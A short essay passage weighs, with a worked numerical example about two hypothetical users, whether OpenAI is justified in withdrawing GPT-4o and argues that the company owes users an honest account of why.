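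If the tools don't work, OpenAI has to make one decision for both Daniel and Ruth. Suppose there is one user like Daniel for every 999 like Ruth, and that he loses 10,000 by keeping the model while each of them loses 8 by giving it up. Withdrawing the model would prevent a loss of 10,000 and cause losses totaling 7,992. OpenAI might then be justified in taking GPT-4o away from Ruth, but it would be asking her to accept a loss for Daniel's safety, and it should tell her so instead of saying that the model was bad for her.
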